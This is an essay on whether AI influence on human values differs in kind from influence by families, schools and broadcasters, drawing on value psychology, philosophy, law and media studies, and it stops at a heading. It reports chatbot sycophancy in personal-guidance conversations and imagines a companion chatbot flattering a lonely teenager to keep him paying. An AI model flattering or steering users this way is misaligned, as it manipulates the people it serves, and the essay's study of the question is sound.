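# Whether AI Shaping of Human Values Differs in Kind from Ordinary Cultural Influence

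## How people come to hold values, and where AI now takes part

People acquire most of their values from other people, first from parents and then from friends, teachers and clergy. Larger institutions, such as states, advertisers, newspapers and television, reach millions at once. Over the past two decades, artificial intelligence (AI) has become another influence. Software now picks many of the posts and videos people see, and since the end of 2022 many people around the world have begun asking chatbots about jobs, illnesses and marriages. Scholars disagree about whether this is a new kind of influence that should be judged differently or needs new protections, or more of what families and broadcasters have always done.

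### Values, priorities, preferences and opinions

A value is something a person considers important across many situations, such as loyalty or achievement. An opinion concerns a single issue, such as whether the town should build a bypass. A preference ranks particular options, such as one flat over another.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, use an everyday case to illustrate how the terms relate. Someone, here called Ana, is offered a better-paid job in another city, but her partner prefers the city where they live now. Ana cares about both getting ahead and her partner, and the situation need not change that. She has to decide how much weight to give each in this decision, and that weighting is her value priority. It leads to a preference for taking the job or turning it down. She may also hold opinions that bear on the choice, for instance that couples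 who live apart during the week usually split up.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If so, someone can change Ana's preference without changing her values, by raising the salary or convincing her that her partner will come round. A lasting change in her priorities would affect not only this decision but also later ones about overtime, children or an ailing parent, most of which nobody has yet discussed with her. So although there is a fair amount of evidence that AI changes opinions, that evidence does not by itself show that AI changes values.

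The best-known classification of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose original theory had ten basic values. In *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divide the same range of values into 19 and arrange them in a circle. People who rate one value highly tend to rate its neighbours highly too, while values on opposite sides of the circle conflict. The 19 values fall into four groups, and the groups into a personal and a social half.

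| Group | Typical values | Opposite group | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | independence, excitement | Conservation | Personal |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, power | Self-transcendence | Personal |
| Conservation | tradition, security | Openness to change | Social |
| Self-transcendence | care for people close by, concern for everyone | Self-enhancement | Social |

Schwartz (2022) holds that people everywhere feel a conflict between openness to change and conservation, and another between self-enhancement and self-transcendence. Ana's dilemma is between achievement and care for someone close to her, which are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle of values.

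Researchers mostly measure values by questionnaire. The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire has 57 items, each a short description of a person, and respondents rate how much that person is like them. Their answers can change for two different reasons. A person's lasting ranking of values usually changes slowly, over years. The values active during a single judgment depend much more on context, and as Rahman and colleagues note, these best predict the choice made at that moment. "The chatbot changed her values" could therefore mean that Ana has become more ambitious, or that ambition mattered more to her than usual on the evening she decided. The temporary change might still end her relationship, but it is different from a lasting one, and evidence for either is weak evidence for the other.

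Short interventions can produce the momentary sort of change. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments in which researchers tried to change people's value priorities and got small to medium effects. After one half-hour exercise, the effect was still detectable four weeks later.

"Small" and "medium" have a conventional meaning in this literature. The usual measure of effect size, written d, is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the spread of individual scores:

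$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

Suppose people who hear a talk about careers rate the importance of achievement at 4.3 on average, on a six-point scale, while people who don't hear it average 4.0. If the standard deviation (the spread of the scores) is 0.75 points, the effect size d is 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means the average listener scores higher than about 66% of the people who heard no talk, compared with 50% if the talk had no effect. d does not measure how long a shift lasts. The chatbot conversations that Rahman and colleagues tested produced shifts of 0.37 to 0.51, which had largely disappeared by the next task.

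### The ordinary channels

Even without AI, people influence each other's values in several ways. One is example. Ana may have learned from watching her mother turn down a promotion to stay near the grandparents, even if nobody commented on it. Another is instruction, where a parent, teacher or priest tells her what partners owe each other, with or without giving reasons. A third is approval and disapproval. Her friends admire the people who left for the capital and go a little quiet when someone stays behind for a boyfriend.

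The remaining channel is the selection of what a person gets to see. Somebody chose Ana's school curriculum and the newspapers in her house, and the size of her town limited whom she could meet. If she has never come across a couple who made a long-distance arrangement work, she will give that option little weight, and she will not experience this as anybody's influence. People seldom react to what never reached them, so selection is harder to answer than instruction, which Ana can at least quote and argue with.

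The channels overlap in practice (a sermon combines instruction with the congregation's nods of approval), and the argument does not depend on keeping them strictly apart. Distinguishing them is useful mainly because AI systems now operate in all of them.

### How AI enters the same channels

Recommender systems select which posts, videos or products each user sees. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that many research papers on these systems treat the task as showing people the items they are most likely to engage with, and assume that people find those items most rewarding. That assumption is a guess about preferences based on clicks and viewing time, and it leaves out what viewers consider important on reflection. AI summaries at the top of search results are also selective, since a reader who stops there sees only what the summary includes.

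Chatbots run on language models, which are AI systems that converse and write after being trained on large amounts of text. A chatbot asked for advice can instruct quite directly, but it also selects what to emphasize, even when it declines to recommend anything. When Ana asks what she should weigh, the reply covers both sides and leaves the choice to her, but it has four paragraphs on salary and career prospects and one on her partner. Rahman and colleagues say of their own example that apparent balance can conceal unequal emphasis. This can also happen when a friend gives advice.

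People receive approval through the tone of a chatbot's replies, especially from companions, the chatbots they treat as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. The known fault is sycophancy, or agreeing too readily with the user. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that the company's chatbot Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A version of Claude classified the conversations automatically, so the exact figures deserve some caution. A later model showed half the rate on relationship questions, in a test built from conversations that had gone wrong before. The higher rates for relationships and spirituality still matter because these topics are close to the centre of what people mean by their values.

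The influence of writing assistants is closest to that of example, since they suggest sentences for the writer to adopt, but the writer then puts their own name to those sentences. Psychologists have long found that people infer their attitudes partly from their own behaviour, so someone who accepts a dozen suggested phrases in praise of ambition may conclude that they value it. In earlier work that Rahman and colleagues describe, people who wrote with a model set up to favour one side of a debate later reported attitudes that leaned the same way.

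The newest products combine several of these roles. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended its personal assistants to a cheaper subscription worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises that they "learn what matters to you" and find ways to help before the user asks, for example by watching for apartments that fit the user's budget and preferences. An assistant that learned of Ana's ambitions could show her flats in the new city before she decided to move. Nobody has reported such a case, but it is well within what OpenAI describes.

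### How many people this reaches

*ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ChatGPT alone has about 1.2 billion weekly users, up from more than 900 million in February. Most of that use has little to do with values. In Anthropic's sample of roughly 639,000 conversations with Claude from March and April 2026, about 6% sought personal guidance, which the company defined as asking what one should do in one's own life. Health and wellness made up 27% of these conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%, so Ana's question would be typical. About 22% of the people seeking guidance mentioned having turned to other sources as well. Anthropic says that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked otherwise.

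Survey results are more mixed and depend heavily on whom the surveys ask and how. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots, about a quarter used them daily, and six in ten read AI search summaries. Far fewer adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice (10%) or companionship (4%) than to search for information (42%), according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Among adults under 30, one in five got emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

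*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a May survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a figure that looks far larger, classing 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users". But the definition includes anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusing oneself. A stricter measure is the 31% of this group who considered their chatbot a friend, or about 8% of adult internet users. Among all the companion users, 53% turned to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, and 39% agreed that it understands them better than most people do. Another finding was that 35% said it agrees with them too much at times, so many users have noticed the sycophancy.

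Young people use these systems more, and in more personal ways. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey, published in November, of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 68% had asked AI for advice, 33% had used it as a companion, and 72% said they spend time online scrolling through short-form content, which recommender systems select. About 93% also had at least one strong in-person friendship, so for most of them AI is one influence among several. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, though Gallup's researchers could not tell whether the use led to the loneliness or the reverse. Some people start using AI even younger. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (OPB, 2026) reports that nearly two in three teens and tweens in the United States use chatbots, both for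 homework and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious.

These surveys show that AI is present where people form and apply their values, and that for a minority it plays something like the role of a friend. None of the surveys measured values.

### How a model comes to favour some values

A language model can favor some values without anyone intending it. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which makes it likely to reproduce outlooks that are common there. They then train it on judgments about what makes a good answer. In one method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model until its answers score well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this typically combines many raters' judgments into a single scale and so overlooks how much people disagree about values.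 In another method, developers write down principles and a model grades answers against them. To improve Claude's relationship advice, for example, Anthropic had the model write two answers to each invented scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's written constitution. Both methods train the model toward somebody's idea of a good answer. In the audits that Rahman and colleagues review, commercial models lean toward the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic populations. The audits describe what models write, which also varies with the wording of the question and partly mirrors the user's values. They do not establish whether readers adopt the values that models favor.

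### Leaving the hard questions for later

Some plans for a world with powerful AI postpone the hardest questions about values. Under these plans, humanity would first get through the arrival of such systems safely, then take its time to work out what a good future would be. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have called this period of deliberation the long reflection. This approach is appealing because people alive now would not have to settle questions on which they disagree and may well be wrong.

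But the plan relies on the later judges to think for themselves. Suppose that in the meantime AI systems have tilted most people somewhat toward personal ambition, or toward whatever outlook the raters happened to reward. The judges would then sincerely approve of a future that suits those values, and might have no way of noticing that AI had influenced them. According to *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of essays on AI alignment (the project of making AI systems act in accordance with human values), AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of values nor prevent legitimate ones. A long reflection would fail if AI had made everyone's present values too comfortable to revise, just as it would if AI had quietly replaced them.

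Anyone who wants to postpone the hard questions therefore needs a reason to think that people's judgment will still be their own when they eventually answer them. The quickest reply is that no special reason is needed, because those people will have got their values from somebody anyway, as every earlier generation did.

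## The objection that values have always been shaped by others

In numbered steps, the objection goes like this:

1. Nobody's values are self-made. People get them from parents, friends, schools, churches and whatever they happened to read.
2. People do not object to this as such.
3. AI is one more influence, and it works by the same means as the rest.
4. Like cases deserve like verdicts.
5. So AI that shapes people's values raises no new concern.

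The four premises show that shaping by AI is not objectionable merely because it is shaping. The conclusion that it raises no new concern also requires the premise that we should judge an influence only by its means, which is doubtful. Most people would judge a teacher who praises hard work in front of a class differently from one who praises it to a pupil he has cut off from everyone else, even though both use the same means. A careful defender will therefore say that AI resembles the older influences in every respect that matters. That much stronger claim needs a separate argument for each respect in which AI might differ.

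The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, since "no new concern" still allows existing concerns to apply to AI. Someone who thinks advertising has spoiled people's values for a century could accept all five steps and still regard AI as a serious problem of a familiar type.

### What "different in kind" could mean

The phrase has at least three readings. On the mechanism reading, AI would have to change values through a causal mechanism that no earlier influence used, as a drug would if it made people care more about status. On the moral-status reading, influence from an AI system would be wrong, or at least suspect, in a way that the same influence from a person would not be, even if the effects were identical. For instance, someone might hold that advice about love should come only from a being that can love.

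The protection reading is about the checks on an influence. People tolerate a good deal of pressure from parents, preachers and newspapers partly because such checks exist. Parents disagree with teachers, sermons end, and newspapers have rivals and can be sued. An influence that used only familiar means but escaped these checks might still call for new rules.

The objection can hold for the method of influence and fail for its combined effect. The chatbot's answer to Ana said far more about her career than about her partner. An ambitious friend might give her the same advice, so the mechanism is not new, though it is arguable whether it is worse coming from software. But Ana talks to several people, and her sister probably leans the other way, which would once have partly cancelled the friend's bias and made it fairly harmless. If the sister has put the same question to the same chatbot,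 the two biases add up instead, even though nobody has used an unfamiliar method of persuasion.

The readings also need different kinds of evidence. Psychologists can study whether AI persuades by a new mechanism, but their findings will not settle whether the usual protections still work. Some of the disagreement about AI and values comes from people answering different questions.

### Values have always drifted

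The economist Robin Hanson, the most prominent advocate of the historical version of the objection, holds that human values have always drifted and that AI is no special reason to worry about this drift. In a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson (2012) observed that values changed faster when human capacities grew faster, so older people increasingly live alongside younger and more powerful generations whose values they dislike.

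His post *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* assumes that humans are culturally very plastic, that their cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If all this is right, people alive today will soon have descendants with very different values, whether or not anyone builds advanced AI.

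Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, turned this reasoning against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published the same day. On Hanson's paraphrase, they argue that one can predict little about what a mind will later want from how it was trained, so powerful AIs will want strange things and will kill people to get them. Hanson replies that this argument proves far too much, because the same steps would show that human descendants whose culture has changed will also be joyless and murderous.

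Some people told Hanson that the difference is speed. He answered that culture should change pretty fast even without AI, and that he was not sure why clock time should matter rather than how much the creatures concerned live through. Others said that human desires are less pliable than those of AIs. Hanson sees a much smaller difference, because culture makes humans quite pliable.

Hanson is writing mainly about how values drift from one generation to the next, and he treats AIs as a kind of descendant with their own values. He does not discuss chatbots that change what a living person cares about, and only part of his argument applies to them.

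In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases several of Hanson's recorded conversations about AI. In one, Hanson describes how adults put children in situations that press them to act as if they shared the adults' values, until the children come to share them. In another, he says argument is a fairly weak source of value change, since people mostly go along with the world as it changes. If so, most of the values people now hold came from pressures nobody reasoned about, and software would be one more such pressure.

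His answer about speed applies less well when the people being changed are already alive. Calendar time matters to them because a life has a more or less fixed length, and courts and schools work by the calendar. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson tells the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that change will not outrun "our" ability to adapt. When Mowshowitz asks who "we" are, Hanson says whoever the dominant actors in the economy are. That may be a reasonable answer about economic growth, but it offers Ana little reassurance because she is unlikely to be one of those actors.

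The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the most direct reply in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024). He grants Hanson the history for the sake of argument and supposes that human values, left alone, would drift until the resulting world was worthless by present standards, even on full reflection. If people care whether the future has any value, he argues, this gives them a reason to steer it more, with or without AI, rather than to accept more drift.

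Hanson often asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks did not keep our values Greek. Carlsmith considers this a poor test because nearly everyone is glad of the process that gave them their values, and even beings who wanted to maximize suffering would be. He would instead ask whether the Greeks, after thinking it through, would be glad of the change. Perhaps someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, in which case later generations did not betray his values by abolishing it. According to Lantz, Mowshowitz argues something similar. But Hanson cannot easily defend past drift in values this way, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with it.

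Carlsmith's reply shows that drift being normal does not make it fine. But it doesn't show that AI is a special case, and if anything it extends the worry to schools, markets and fashion. He also admits to some discomfort about controlling the values of future people. Hanson, meanwhile, is less relaxed about drift than his posts on AI suggest. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, an interview about cultural drift, he says that changes of values typically end a fight between factions, that the winners then have stories about why everyone should be happy with the result, and that it is unclear how far to trust them. A reply to the post *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* fairly describes the remaining difference, which is that drift is not specific to AI but AI makes it urgent because everything changes faster.

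One of Carlsmith's examples also shows the limits of past generations as a precedent. A boulder is rolling toward a button that will create Sally, who wants nothing but paperclips. Someone diverts it toward another button, which creates Bill, who has ordinary moral principles. Carlsmith says this person has not brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Much of the drift in values between generations is similar, because new people arrive with new values. But Ana already exists and has values, so whoever changes them is doing something to her. Better precedents for her case are influences on living people, such as schools, churches and advertising, which have a more mixed record.

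### Large models as a cultural technology

The best support for premise 3, that AI works by the same means as older influences, comes from *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025). Farrell and colleagues see large models as a new way for people to use what others have found out, following writing, print, libraries and internet search. They reject the view that these models are intelligent agents in the making.

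They also compare models to markets and bureaucracies. A market price compresses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into a single number, which is useful even though it leaves out most of the detail. A language model produces a similarly incomplete summary of a huge body of text, and can rework it on request. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing, through the software, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. On this view, Ana is consulting a summary of what many people have written about jobs and partners.

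This is a strong case for continuity, but Farrell and colleagues still see reasons to worry. They say that models have more potential impact if they belong with print and markets, because those technologies helped to transform whole societies in the 18th and 19th centuries. They add that people had to build other institutions to temper the effects, such as editors, peer review and libel laws for print, and deposit insurance and a securities regulator for markets. These institutions took long, deliberate effort to build, worked unevenly and needed constant revision. Farrell and colleagues also worry that a few owners control the models, mainly because those owners could keep most of the economic benefit. So the leading advocates of premise 3 would probably reject the conclusion, at least on the protection reading.

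Even on the mechanism reading, their view allows for new means of influence. Shalizi (2025), a co-author of the *Science* paper, defines a cultural technology as one that modifies the process by which ideas pass between minds. By that definition printing was a new mechanism, although readers' eyes and brains stayed the same. Whether AI works "by the same means" therefore depends on which part of the process one considers. Ana probably reads a chatbot's answer much as she reads a letter, but the two are written in quite different ways.

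The claim that models are not agents has since become harder to defend. Farrell and Shalizi repeat it in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they call it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. But companies now sell assistants that look for flats before anyone has asked them to, which no library does. This does little to weaken the objection, because AI influence has old precedents whether the systems are tools, like print and television, or agents, like teachers and matchmakers.

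### Somebody has to arrange the choices

Another defence starts from the fact that influence is unavoidable. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea in *Nudge* (2008), call the setting in which people make decisions "choice architecture". A cafeteria has to put its dishes in some order, and the order affects what people eat, so the manager may as well choose one that does people good. *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* (Pedersen 2022) describes how proponents of such policies rely on this inevitability.

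The argument applies well to chatbots. Any answer to Ana has to mention one consideration first and give each a certain amount of space. A model that declined to answer would also influence her, by leaving her with whatever she had heard last. So it makes little sense to demand that AI have no effect on people's priorities.

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010) reply that deliberate steering is not excusable just because influence is inevitable. In a passage that Pedersen quotes, they allow that choices nobody had designed might have been "just as strongly influenced" by flaws in people's thinking. They say calculated shaping still differs because it imposes one agent's will on another. Collins, in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes their contrast between a driver who wears a seat belt only because the law requires it and a person who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal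 message. The driver has still chosen, from a narrowed set of options, but the other person has lost some control over his own deliberation. According to Gingerich (2015), Hausman and Welch think that sort of loss is, on the face of it, at least as great a threat to liberty as open coercion.

Not everyone accepts this, and Pedersen goes on to defend intentional shaping. Parmer (2023) argues in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* that a nudge can be compatible with good reasoning, but sees a separate danger in this compatibility, because a designer can rely on people to guide themselves sensibly toward the designer's own ends.

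If Hausman and Welch are right, a lot depends on whether anyone intends the bias in a chatbot's answers. A model may favour careers over partners only because its training text did, in which case nobody has imposed their will on Ana. But if the developer audits the model and finds the imbalance, leaving it alone becomes as much a decision as correcting it. The distinction between steering and mere influence therefore weakens as developers learn more about their products, and they are learning a good deal. A defender of the objection can fairly answer that a mother who notices that she only praises ambition is in the same position, although her decision affects one or two children and the developer's affects far more people.

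### "Ordinary" influence is not one class

Premise 1 is true if it means that nobody builds their values from nothing, but false if it means that people contribute nothing themselves. Even Hanson, in Lantz's paraphrase, says that school and cultural pressure shape people, who rebel where they can. One possible difference between AI and a parent is how much room each leaves for rebellion, and premise 1 does not rule that out.

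Premise 2 is the most vulnerable part of the argument. People object to many kinds of influence, though not to influence as such. They condemn cults that isolate their recruits and states that fill schools with propaganda. Quebec and Sweden restrict advertising to young children. None of these influences needed AI, and they often work by the same means as a happy family. A cult that showers newcomers with affection, for example, is using approval, just as parents do. Philosophers disagree about what makes these cases wrong, but hardly anyone thinks they are acceptable because they are ordinary.

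This also affects premise 4. Similar cases do deserve similar verdicts, but "ordinary cultural influence" covers both acceptable and unacceptable cases, so one has to say which of them AI resembles. A chatbot that lays out the considerations and invites disagreement looks like a decent teacher, while a companion that flatters a lonely 14-year-old so that he keeps paying looks more like the advertisers that Quebec restricted. Applied consistently, premise 4 would permit the chatbot and restrict the companion.

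The most defensible version of the objection is that, even granting all this, societies already have categories for acceptable teaching, undue influence, deceptive advertising and so on, and every case of AI influence will fall into one of them. We would then only need to apply existing verdicts carefully. This may well be true of many cases, but it assumes that the old categories still separate acceptable from unacceptable influence correctly when an influence becomes much easier to exert, more constant or more widespread.

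### When more of the same calls for a new rule

Defenders of the objection often reply that such changes are only a matter of degree. The US Supreme Court faced a similar argument about surveillance in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI suspected Timothy Carpenter of taking part in a series of robberies. With a court order but no warrant, it got 12,898 records of his phone's location over 127 days, or about 101 a day. Under earlier rulings, the police needed no warrant for a suspect's bank records or the numbers he had dialled, because he had voluntarily given that information to a company. The government argued that location records were just another kind of business record.

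The Court disagreed by five votes to four. In the majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Chief Justice John Roberts calls location records a "qualitatively different category". The government had in effect treated the phone companies as ordinary witnesses, but Roberts answers that, unlike a nosy neighbour who notices comings and goings, they are always alert and forget almost nothing.

Police have always been able to follow a suspect around town, but following someone for weeks took so many officers and so much money that they rarely did it. That expense protected nearly everyone's privacy, although nobody had designed it to. Once phone records made tracking almost free, the Court used a legal rule to restore that protection. This is the protection reading of "different in kind", applied to privacy.

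Justice Anthony Kennedy made a similar objection in his dissent, calling the majority's line "unprincipled and unworkable". He pointed out that without a warrant, the police could still collect months of records of someone's card purchases and phone calls, but no more than six days of rather imprecise location records. Someone might similarly ask why a chatbot's bias toward careers deserves special rules when a best-selling self-help book can have the same bias.

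The U.S. Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in *Chatrie v. United States* complicates the lesson. Police investigating a credit union robbery had obtained about two hours of a man's location history from Google. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that *Carpenter* had dealt with days or months of data, so the main issue was whether obtaining a few hours of data is also a search. The Court held that it is. It rejected the idea that constitutional protection starts only once an intrusion "goes too far", and left a lower court to decide whether the unusual warrant was good enough.

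The quantity of data helped to justify a new rule, but the rule does not depend on the quantity in each case. Rules about AI influence could work the same way. The combined effect of many millions of conversations might be the reason for a rule, perhaps a duty to disclose known biases, that would apply to every conversation. Those who sided with Kennedy may instead see a warning here, because the majority called its decision narrow in 2018 and eight years later the same reasoning covers two hours of data.

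The analogy is limited because the Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not companies, and giving advice is not a search. The *Carpenter* majority also stressed that people can hardly take part in modern life without a phone, whereas many American adults still do without chatbots. But the case does establish that calling something "only a difference of degree" does not settle the argument. Anyone who wants new rules for AI still has to identify which protection has been lost, as the Court did, and show that the loss has occurred.

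### Ten thousand tutors

The substitution test checks whether something blamed on AI would be just as troubling without it. We take one feature of an AI system, imagine a human institution with the same feature, and ask whether our verdict changes. Hanson's argument against Yudkowsky and Soares is a test of this kind, with human descendants in place of AIs.

Suppose a company employs ten thousand human tutors. They are kind and cheap, and their pupils end up asking them about work and love as well as algebra. The pupils don't know that all the tutors read their answers from one script, which head office writes. The script contains four times as much about careers as about partners.

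Many people would find this company disturbing, even if they would not mind any one of its tutors. They would object to the shared, hidden script whether people or machines read it out. That supports the objection on the moral-status reading. It does not show that there is no new concern, because hardly anyone has ever been able to run such a company, so nobody has had to decide what rules it should follow. The closest real examples are perhaps a national curriculum or a catechism, which voters, parents and rival churches in many countries argue about in public. Someone who sees nothing wrong with the tutors, however, should either accept a chatbot with the same feature or identify another feature that makes it worse.

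The comparison between tutors and chatbots is inexact. Real tutors get bored, skip lines, soften the parts they disagree with and sometimes talk to journalists. If the example stipulates that its tutors never do these things, then humans could not staff the company, and people's intuitions about it are less reliable. It may be more useful to count the tutors' indiscipline as one of the protections that software lacks. The example also exaggerates how uniform chatbots are, since they do not read from a literal script and their answers differ from user to user.

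We can also reverse the test by keeping the AI and removing the script. In this version, thousands of chatbots are trained separately and have leanings as varied as those of human tutors. If the worry disappears, the script caused it. Any worry that remains must be about something else, perhaps that nobody at the other end of the conversation cares what happens to Ana.

The test helps to identify what a worry is about, but not how big the worry should be. That depends on how much the tutors change anyone's values. If the pupils ignore them, the script hardly matters, and the same is true of parents, schools and television.

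## How strongly families, schools and broadcasters shape values

Anyone who says that AI shapes values more powerfully than older influences needs to know how powerful those influences were. People's own impressions are not much help, because nobody knows what they would have been like with different parents or no television. Researchers have instead compared people who received an influence with otherwise similar people who did not, for example because a new textbook reached one province a year before another.

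Even the best of these studies rarely measure values in the strict sense. They usually measure trust in officials, dislike of a minority, or the number of births. These outcomes probably reflect values to some degree, but they also have other causes. For example, a woman may have fewer children because she cares more about independence or because contraceptives became easier to get.

### Governments that rewrote the lessons

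Between 2004 and 2010, almost all of China's provinces replaced their high-school politics textbooks, a few provinces at a time. The central government decided the content, and its documents listed the attitudes it wanted to instil. Pupils who started high school just before their province switched used the old books for all three years, while those one year behind them used only the new ones.

Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University students in 2013, about one to four years after they left school. They compared year groups from the same province, and used provinces that did not switch textbooks in those years to account for differences between year groups that would have arisen anyway. Students who had used the new textbooks trusted officials more, thought China more democratic and were warier of free markets. These effects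 were small, mostly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations.

Cantoni and colleagues also calculated a persuasion rate, the share of people without a given view who adopt it because of the influence:

$$f = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

Here p₁ is the share who hold the view after exposure and p₀ the share who would have held it anyway. The median rate was 8%. If half the students would have held a view without the new textbooks, a rate of 8% means 54% held it with them. Earlier researchers estimated rates of 3–8% for Fox News and 4–5% for Serbian radio heard in Croatia, so the textbooks were at least as persuasive as partisan broadcasters.

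The government did not get everything it wanted. Students' sense of national identity hardly changed. The new books encouraged concern for the environment, but students' concern fell, if anything. Students also did not become clearly more active in politics, though they had few opportunities to be.

Only 18.6% of the university's undergraduates answered the survey, and they belonged to an elite. Cantoni and colleagues later questioned 347 students who had not replied the first time, and the effects were in the same direction as in the first survey for 8 of 12 groups of questions. About six would match by chance, so this is modest support overall, although the results on trust in officials held up well.

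Nazi Germany is a much more extreme case. The regime rebuilt the whole curriculum around race and made the Hitler Youth compulsory, so it reached nearly every German child. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used national surveys from 1996 and 2006, more than half a century after the regime fell, with about 5,300 respondents in 264 towns and cities. It classed people as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions about Jews. Among people born outside the 1930s, 3.6% met this definition. The share was 5.8 percentage points higher among those born in the 1930s, after adjustment for education and other characteristics.

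The 1930s generation scored 0.35 points higher on a broader average of seven questions, a d of about 0.3. That average includes questions about equal rights and about Jewish neighbours and relatives, so it comes closer to measuring values than most survey measures do.

The German study's weakness is its lack of a group of children who escaped the schooling. People born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, hunger and defeat, and comparing birth decades cannot fully separate the effects of these experiences from the effects of what teachers told them. Men born in the 1920s were exposed to the schooling for longer, yet they do not include unusually many committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth think that the most fanatical of these men died in the Waffen-SS, and they show that fewer men of that age survived in the more antisemitic towns. This is plausible, but they offered it to explain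 why the expected pattern was missing.

Both cases support the objection that AI's influence on values is nothing new, whether or not such schooling counts as indoctrination. Governments have long been able to decide what a whole generation hears, and the effects can outlast the government.

### Soap operas in Brazil and Rwanda

Broadcasters have sometimes had large effects without planning them. Brazil's military rulers, in power from 1964, promoted the television network Rede Globo to unify the country. Globo soon had a near-monopoly on producing Brazilian soap operas, or novelas, and a typical novela drew 60 to 80 million viewers. Of the leading female characters aged 50 or younger in its main novelas between 1965 and 1999, 72% had no children and 21% had one. In 1970 the average Brazilian woman could expect to have nearly six children.

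The rulers had no policy of reducing births, and for a time even advertising contraceptives was illegal. Some of Globo's writers did want to promote new ideas about women's independence. But families on screen were small partly because a plot about four or five families becomes unmanageable if they are large.

Globo's signal reached different areas in different years. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) found that women in areas with coverage had significantly fewer children, especially poorer women and those past their mid-twenties. An earlier version of the paper (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) estimated that coverage lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.6 percentage points, from an average of about 9%, an effect similar to that of two more years of schooling. Births fell when the signal arrived and were still lower ten years later.

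Television nevertheless accounts for little of Brazil's decline in fertility. Coverage reduced the average number of births per woman by about 0.03, while the total fall between 1970 and 1991 was about 0.6.

Globo reached richer areas first, which could have skewed the result, but La Ferrara and colleagues found that births had not begun to fall faster before the signal arrived. They also found some evidence that the stories had an effect, and not just the presence of a television set. In about a third of the areas with coverage, the 20 most popular names for newborns included that of a leading character in a novela aired that year, compared with 8.5% of other areas. A rival network that relied on imported programmes had no detectable effect on births. The census did not record what women cared about, so the change in values is inferred from their behaviour.

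The nongovernmental organization LaBenevolencija made a more deliberate attempt to shape values in Rwanda with *New Dawn*, a nationally broadcast radio drama about two villages whose quarrel resembled the one between Hutus and Tutsis before the 1994 genocide. *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) reports a study of its effects on 480 adults in 12 communities. Paluck matched the communities in pairs and randomly chose which of each pair would hear *New Dawn* and which would hear a soap opera about health. Every month for a year, researchers brought four 20-minute episodes, about 16 hours in total, for neighbours to hear together.

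At the end of the year, *New Dawn* listeners were no more likely than the others to hold the beliefs that the programme taught, such as that mass violence builds up gradually or that bystanders share responsibility for it. But their view of how people do and should behave had changed. For someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of advising their children to marry within their own group, listening to the programme lowered that chance to about 40%. The two groups also behaved differently when the researchers gave each community a stereo to share. People who had listened to the health programme usually agreed at once to let a local official look after it, while *New Dawn* listeners more often objected and suggested managing it themselves.

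The study covered only six pairs of communities, and Paluck leaves open whether the changes lasted. Norms and personal beliefs are also harder to separate than the headline result suggests, because what people would tell their own children about marriage partly reflects their values. Still, the study suggests that an influence can change how people treat each other before it changes their convictions, and a researcher who asked only about convictions would have missed that change.

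### What parents pass on

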